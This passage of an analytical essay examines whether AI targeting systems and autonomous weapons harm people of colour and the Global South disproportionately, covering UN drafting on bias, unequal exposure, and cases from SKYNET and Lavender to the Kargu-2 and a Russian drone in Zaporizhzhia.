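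Human Rights Watch responds to the comparison with soldiers by arguing that people can learn to check their biases and can be held accountable for them. Experiments by the psychologist Joshua Correll and colleagues partly support the first point. In a video game that required quick decisions about whether to shoot, both Denver police officers and civilians shot armed Black men faster than armed white men, but the officers' final decisions showed less racial bias than the civilians'.

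Acheson (2025), in *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI*, argues that AI amplifies human bias as well as reproducing it, partly because every copy of a flawed program makes the same mistake, whereas a soldier's prejudice affects only the people that soldier meets. But engineers can also correct every copy at once.

An audit could also narrow the accountability gap by giving commanders the kind of warning that the police of Zura ignored. Such a warning matters even if nobody intends harm, since SIPRI points out that an army can breach its duty to take precautions through negligence.

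### Accuracy and exposure

A system that is equally accurate for every population could still do most of its harm to one of them if it scans more people there. In a hypothetical example, a system scans 100,000 people in region A and 1,000,000 in region B, and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 people in each region as a threat. It makes 10 errors in A and 100 in B. If its error rate were ten times higher in B, it would make 1,000 errors there. Removing that bias would spare 900 people, but B would still have ten times as many errors as A.

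An audit would now find no bias, because everyone the system scans runs the same risk. But if two million people live in each region, the system scans half of B's population and only a twentieth of A's, so a resident of B is still ten times as likely as a resident of A to be its victim. Engineers can fix biased error but not unequal exposure, which is a separate problem.

This is the best reply to Arkin on Chengeta's behalf, because better recognition does not change whom an army chooses to target. It might even increase people's exposure to autonomous weapons, if commanders deploy the weapons more widely because they trust them. However, the reply assumes that states will use these weapons mostly against people of colour, and accuracy tests cannot show whether they will.

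Most of the experts SIPRI consulted wanted to keep autonomous weapons out of populated areas and limit them to targets that are military by nature, such as weapons depots. They proposed this to remedy bias, but it would also reduce exposure. In the example, keeping the system away from people would prevent all 1,000 errors in B, while better training data would prevent 900.

### How the UN drafts treat bias

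Chengeta recalled in 2020 that a paragraph in a draft of the UN expert group's 2019 report had warned that autonomous armed drones might worsen racial and gender discrimination. No state objected during the discussion, he wrote, but the paragraph was missing from the version that delegates received that evening. South Africa and Canada asked why, but it was not restored. Two years later, states were divided over a proposed reference to "social biases, including gender and racial bias", according to The Global Observatory's *AI is Often Biased* (2021).

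In May 2023, the Philippines asked for text naming racial and gender bias. Canada wanted to add ethnicity, age and disability, and Mexico wanted states to prevent bias, not just mitigate it. The next day's draft did not mention race. The final report encouraged measures to reduce automation bias and "unintended bias".

In March 2024 nine states, including Austria, Canada and Mexico, submitted a working paper on bias to the expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). Bode (2024), in *Falling under the radar*, called that session's debate the group's most substantive on the subject so far. But in September the draft that followed referred to "unwanted" bias in data sets, according to *The issue of bias* (Colijn and Podar, 2024), and by December 2025 the word was "unintended" again. The December draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), recommends that states prevent and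 mitigate such bias "as much as possible" but does not mention race or gender.

"Unintended" is a poor choice of word, partly because it recalls the "unintended engagements" to which Chengeta objected. It also means the recommendation may not cover the bias that results when an army deliberately treats all men of military age as fighters. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the group in March, asked for "algorithmic bias" instead. It added that states cannot eliminate such bias, and gave this as one reason to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

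The final round of drafting began on 31 August 2026. In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch urged states to keep the references to bias. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Ukraine wanted to replace "should" with "must", arguing that reducing bias is part of an army's duty to take precautions. Peru preferred "to the extent feasible" to "as much as possible". On 3 September Armenia welcomed the safeguards on bias in the revised draft, while France reminded delegates that the text was not a treaty. The group adopted its report by consensus the next day, and the talks will continue until 2028 (Stanciuc, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, 2026).

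## Where AI weapons have been used and tested

Chengeta predicts in his Chatham House chapter that autonomous weapons will disproportionately harm people of colour and civilians in the Muslim world. He and Manyatera add in the *Midlands State University Law Review* that diplomats should look at where states have already used armed drones.

Campaigners also claim that poorer countries serve as testing grounds for new weapons. Chengeta does not appear to have made this claim in print. His closest statement is a complaint about companies that seek African faces to train recognition software. Stop Killer Robots makes the claim on its page about race, but only about past weapons. *The Global South and Autonomous Weapons Controls* (Hoppenbrouwers, 2024) reports that a Palestinian delegation applied it to AI at a 2024 conference in Vienna, warning that such systems were likely "to be tested on populations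 of the Global South".

### Bugsplat and SKYNET

Chengeta's examples are two American programs, bugsplat and SKYNET, neither of which is a weapon. He takes them from the political scientist John Emery. Bugsplat estimates how far the blast from a bomb will spread, and is named after the shape of the estimate on a map, which looks like a squashed insect. American planners used it for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, partly to find ways to hit a target while killing fewer civilians.

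Chengeta writes that bugsplat has "caused immense suffering" among civilians in the Middle East. That overstates its role, since people chose the targets and approved the strikes. But an estimate like bugsplat's can make deaths easier to approve. In 2003 American commanders needed the defence secretary's permission for any air strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. The New York Times reported that they proposed more than 50 such strikes and he approved them all.

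In 2015, The Intercept published slides about SKYNET that Edward Snowden had leaked from the US National Security Agency. The program searched mobile-phone records from Pakistan for people whose travel and calls resembled those of al-Qaeda couriers. The people it flagged included Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, whose work included interviewing militants. He denied belonging to al-Qaeda.

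The SKYNET slides refer to about 55 million people and give a false alarm rate of 0.18 per cent at one setting. At that rate, screening all of them would have wrongly flagged about 99,000 people. A later version had a rate of 0.008 per cent, which would still have wrongly flagged about 4,400. But nobody has shown publicly that a SKYNET score led to a drone strike.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Writers often cite Libya as the first place where an autonomous weapon attacked people. In March 2020 the UN-recognised government in Tripoli began an offensive against the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. A UN panel of experts reported a year later that drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's convoys and retreating soldiers. The International Committee of the Red Cross reprints the passage in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

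The panel's wording leaves it unclear which weapons hit whom, because it describes the attackers as combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". The panel wrote that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, which describes how they were set up rather than a particular strike. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the panel did not say whether anyone was hurt.

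STM, the Turkish state-owned company that makes the Kargu-2, denied the story. Its chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, said an operator presses a button and can cancel the attack until the last moment, The EurAsian Times reported. İsmail Demir, then Turkey's head of defence procurement, said the Turkish armed forces have a clear procedure for giving the final order, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. Both men had an interest in denying the story. Demir was also describing Turkish procedure, whereas UNIDIR's *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* identifies the users as members of the Tripoli government's forces.

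The panel's evidence was thin, however. War and the pandemic kept its members away, so they relied mostly on witnesses and social media. Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye* points out that without equipment to intercept the drones' radio signals, it is hard to see how anyone could know the drones were flying on their own. ADF Magazine, which the US military's Africa Command publishes, calls the evidence inconclusive, but also writes that a Kargu-2 pursued and killed Haftar's men. Chengeta and Manyatera write that the UN report "indicated that AWS were deployed in Libya" and mention STM's denial only in a footnote.

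Even if the panel was right, the case only partly fits Chengeta's argument. The people attacked were in Africa, but their attackers were Libyan and used a Turkish weapon. Turkey was not one of the European powers that partitioned Africa, although the Ottoman Empire ruled Libya until Italy invaded in 1911.

### Lavender in Gaza

The evidence about Israel's Lavender is much more detailed. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published interviews with six intelligence officers who had used AI targeting systems in Gaza. They said that Lavender scored most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents on how likely they were to be militants, and had at one point marked 37,000 people. One officer said they spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly checking that the target was a man. Officers also said that early in the war the army was willing to kill 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on one junior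 militant.

The army had reportedly checked a sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender was right about nine times in ten. If that held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Hoppenbrouwers quotes one officer who said that "the machine did it coldly" and "that made it easier."

The Israeli military replied that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether a person is one. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence, said the output was not a list of people eligible for attack, and said analysts must examine each target independently. This contradicts the officers' accounts of what the list was for and how carefully people checked it. The officers were anonymous, but several gave similar accounts of their own work, and Israel has not published records that would show which account is correct.

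Lavender is an AI targeting system, not an autonomous weapon, but it is a clear case of unequal exposure because the army used it to score almost an entire population.

### Drones in Africa

Drones piloted by people have killed large numbers of African civilians. ISS's *Is Africa the next frontier for autonomous weapons?* cites the research group Drone Wars UK, which counted nearly 1,000 civilians killed in 50 incidents between November 2021 and November 2024 and regards this as an absolute minimum.

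In one of the worst such strikes, in December 2023, a Nigerian army drone bombed a Muslim religious gathering in the village of Tudun Biri and killed at least 85 people. The army said it had mistaken the villagers' movements for those of armed bandits. Experts at SIPRI's workshop imagined a biased weapon making almost the same mistake, but here soldiers from the victims' own country made it.

Many of the drones came from China or from Turkey, which has nearly two-thirds of the world market for armed drones, according to ISS. ISS expects these suppliers to bring in the autonomous versions they are developing. In the cases recorded so far, African governments have used imported weapons at home. This supports the prediction that Africans will be among the victims more than the prediction that former colonial powers will do the killing.

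### Ukraine

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone flew towards a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine. It hit a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. The original report is Kramer (2026), *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, in the New York Times. Ukrainian officers and investigators told Kramer that people had programmed the drone to go to that gas station, where it picked the exact object to strike, probably a propane tank.

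According to Meduza's summary, *NYT* (2026), the investigators found no antenna on the drones they examined, and none of the roughly six that attacked that day was transmitting. Each drone carried a camera and a Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that the American company Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars. The one from the fatal strike was not encrypted, and officials said they could see the terrain images it used to navigate and code listing the kinds of object it was trained to attack. Nvidia confirmed the minicomputer's model from photographs.

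This is stronger evidence than the UN panel had in Libya, though most of it comes from one side in the war. The wreckage officials showed reporters was from two other drones. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told Kramer that these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system.

The software was looking for a tank and missed, so the strike is not a clear case of a machine choosing to kill a person. A human decision to send an explosive drone to a gas station put Bubynets in danger, and whoever made that decision could answer for it in court.

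Ukrainian officials say Russia has been testing autonomous drones over Zaporizhzhia since May, and Ukraine has tested its own in Russian-occupied Crimea. Russia is also testing a version of its larger Shahed drone that finds targets by thermal imaging, according to a Ukrainian general cited in Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*.

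Ukraine is also a testing ground for American technology. It attacks Russian convoys with the Hornet, a drone that apparently flies itself for part of its mission. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026) names its maker as Perennial Autonomy, a company that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, founded and financed.

### Comparing the cases

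| Case and place | Developer | User | People targeted | Autonomy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugsplat, Iraq, 2003 | United States | United States | Iraqi forces and leaders | None: estimated blast damage | Strong |
| SKYNET, Pakistan, slides published 2015 | United States | United States | Suspected al-Qaeda couriers | None: flagged people | Strong for the program; no public link to a strike |
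| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | STM, Turkey | Tripoli government's forces | Haftar's retreating forces | Disputed | Weak |
| Lavender, Gaza, from 2023 | Israel | Israel | Suspected Palestinian militants | None: people approved the targets | Fairly strong; Israel disputes it |
| Piloted drones, several African countries, 2021–24 | Turkey, China and others | Mainly African governments | Armed groups; many civilians killed | None known | Strong for the deaths |
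| Molniya, Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Russia, with an Nvidia computer | Russia | A gas station; three civilians killed | Software chose the exact object | Fairly strong, but mostly from Ukrainian officials |
| Hornet, Russian-occupied Ukraine, 2026 | Perennial Autonomy, United States | Ukraine | Russian convoys | Partial; details unclear | Moderate |

In the Global South cases with the best evidence of harm, people chose the targets, sometimes from a list generated by software. The two cases most likely to involve an autonomous weapon are Libya and Zaporizhzhia, and Zaporizhzhia is in Europe.

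There is no complete list of strikes with autonomous weapons, so nobody can calculate what share of them hit the Global South. The known cases are also the ones that outsiders could investigate. Ukraine recovers Russian wreckage and has good reason to show it to journalists, but investigators may never reach the site of a strike in the Sahel.

It is also hard to verify that a machine selected the target. A drone with no antenna might have been flying to fixed coordinates rather than choosing a target. Another might have a radio link or an autonomous mode, and the wreckage may not show whether either was used. In *Artificial intelligence, surveillance and war crimes in Africa*, Kayuni (2026) raises the same difficulty for courts, as African forces increasingly use facial recognition, intercepted calls and drone surveillance, and prosecutors must work out who was responsible for what followed.

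### Testing grounds

The testing claim has some historical support. The United States exploded 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958, and France set off its first in Algeria in 1960, while it still ruled the country. Fred Lubang, a campaigner from the Philippines, offers weaker examples in The Diplomat's *Weaponized AI in Southeast Asia* (2019). He calls Asia a testing ground because of the atomic bombs dropped on Japan, Agent Orange in Vietnam, and armed drones in Pakistan and Afghanistan. These examples are weaker because Japan was itself an empire in 1945, and because using a new weapon in a war is different from choosing a place to test it.

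*Autonomous Weapons Systems in Africa* describes some African countries as becoming testing grounds for foreign-made weapons. Good evidence that AI weapons are being tested this way would be a developer sending an unfinished system to a poorer country to learn from the results. Libya might be an example if STM used the fighting there to improve the Kargu-2, but the UN panel's account does not show that it did. ISS predicts that Africa will probably become a "proving ground" unless it gains a clearer voice in the rules.

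Britain has recently tested new drones in Kenya, its former colony, according to *British drones tested in Kenya despite ongoing murder scandal* (Glenton, 2025), an article on the left-wing site The Canary. The British army regularly trains in Kenya, so this is a case of testing in a former colony rather than on its people.

Russia, by contrast, has literally been testing weapons on a population. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia's autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia had been aiming at fuel pumps, propane tanks and recruitment centres. The Help Net Security opinion article *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026) calls the war in Ukraine a proving ground. There is no comparable evidence for any African case.

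### African faces

Chengeta's complaint about data is easier to document. China made an agreement with Zimbabwe, his home country, to install facial recognition from the Chinese company CloudWalk in Harare. The deal gave Zimbabwe a way to watch its population and CloudWalk African faces to train its software on. CFR's *Exporting Repression* reports similar deals in Angola and Ethiopia and describes Beijing as using developing countries as laboratories for surveillance technology.

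These deals support part of Chengeta and Manyatera's argument. They write of "Western and Chinese companies", but the one article they cite for this is about Beijing. China had no colonies in Africa, and Zimbabwe's own government agreed to hand over the facial data, probably without asking the people concerned. The deal is for surveillance, and there is no public evidence that the data have been used in a weapon. ADF Magazine describes the Kargu-2 in Libya as having facial recognition software, but does not link it to any African dataset.

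### Race, power and effect

Finding a racial motive, an imbalance of military power or an unequal effect does not prove the other two.

There is no public evidence in any of these cases that anyone designed the system to target people, or aimed it at them, because of their race. The question is most contested in the case of Gaza. In its genocide case against Israel at the International Court of Justice, South Africa quotes dehumanising remarks by Israeli officials about Palestinians, but these remarks concern the war as a whole and do not show how Lavender scored people.

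Unequal power explains more. Owuamanam (2026), a Jesuit who has done humanitarian work in Nigeria, compares autonomous weapons with the Maxim gun, an early machine gun that British forces used in 1893 to defeat the Ndebele in what is now Zimbabwe. He argues that a side that can kill without risking its own soldiers has less reason to hesitate, and that the people it kills will be those who cannot build such weapons or deter their use. This account fits Pakistan and Gaza well, and it does not depend on anyone being racist.

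One objection is that the technology is spreading. More than 40 countries now have armed drones, up from fewer than ten in 2010, and over 65 non-state armed groups have drones of some kind. Owuamanam accepts these figures and expects autonomous weapons to spread in the same way, with the powerful getting them first and then anyone being able to get and use them. That is a reasonable reply, but the second stage would look less like colonial rule than like the drone wars already under way in Africa, in which governments and rebels of the same country attack each other with imported drones.

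AI weapons can affect groups unequally even without a discriminatory motive or a colonial power. SKYNET searched Pakistani records and Lavender scored people in Gaza, so all of their errors fell on Pakistanis and Palestinians. This unequal effect is the best-supported part of Chengeta's prediction, at least for AI targeting systems.

Critics also point out that countries in the Global South are not united on autonomous weapons. Hoppenbrouwers found that a country's strategic position predicts its view of these weapons better than membership of the Global South does. India considers existing law sufficient. Turkey opposes new law and makes the Kargu-2, while Pakistan favours restrictions but is funding military AI in case India gets ahead.

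Ishmael Bhila, a researcher whose organisation belongs to Stop Killer Robots, answered this objection in a 2023 interview with RSIL, a Pakistani institute for international law. He conceded that the term "Global South" is almost useless for explaining which states take which side in the UN talks, because it groups China and India with states that have no such weapons. But he pointed out that Libya did not develop the Kargu-2 and was only where others used it. He also defended a non-Western approach to making international law, arguing that all states should have a real say in the rules. Only 17 of Africa's 54 countries had spoken in the expert group since 2017. This argument concerns who writes the law, so Turkey's exports do not weaken it.

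Ukraine is harder to fit into Chengeta's argument. It is much poorer than Western Europe, and Russian emperors ruled most of it for over a century, so it could arguably count as part of the Global South under his broad definition. Including it would make Zaporizhzhia an example of colonial violence, and some Ukrainians describe the war that way. But most Ukrainians are white, so the example would also count against the claim that these weapons are used mainly against people of colour.
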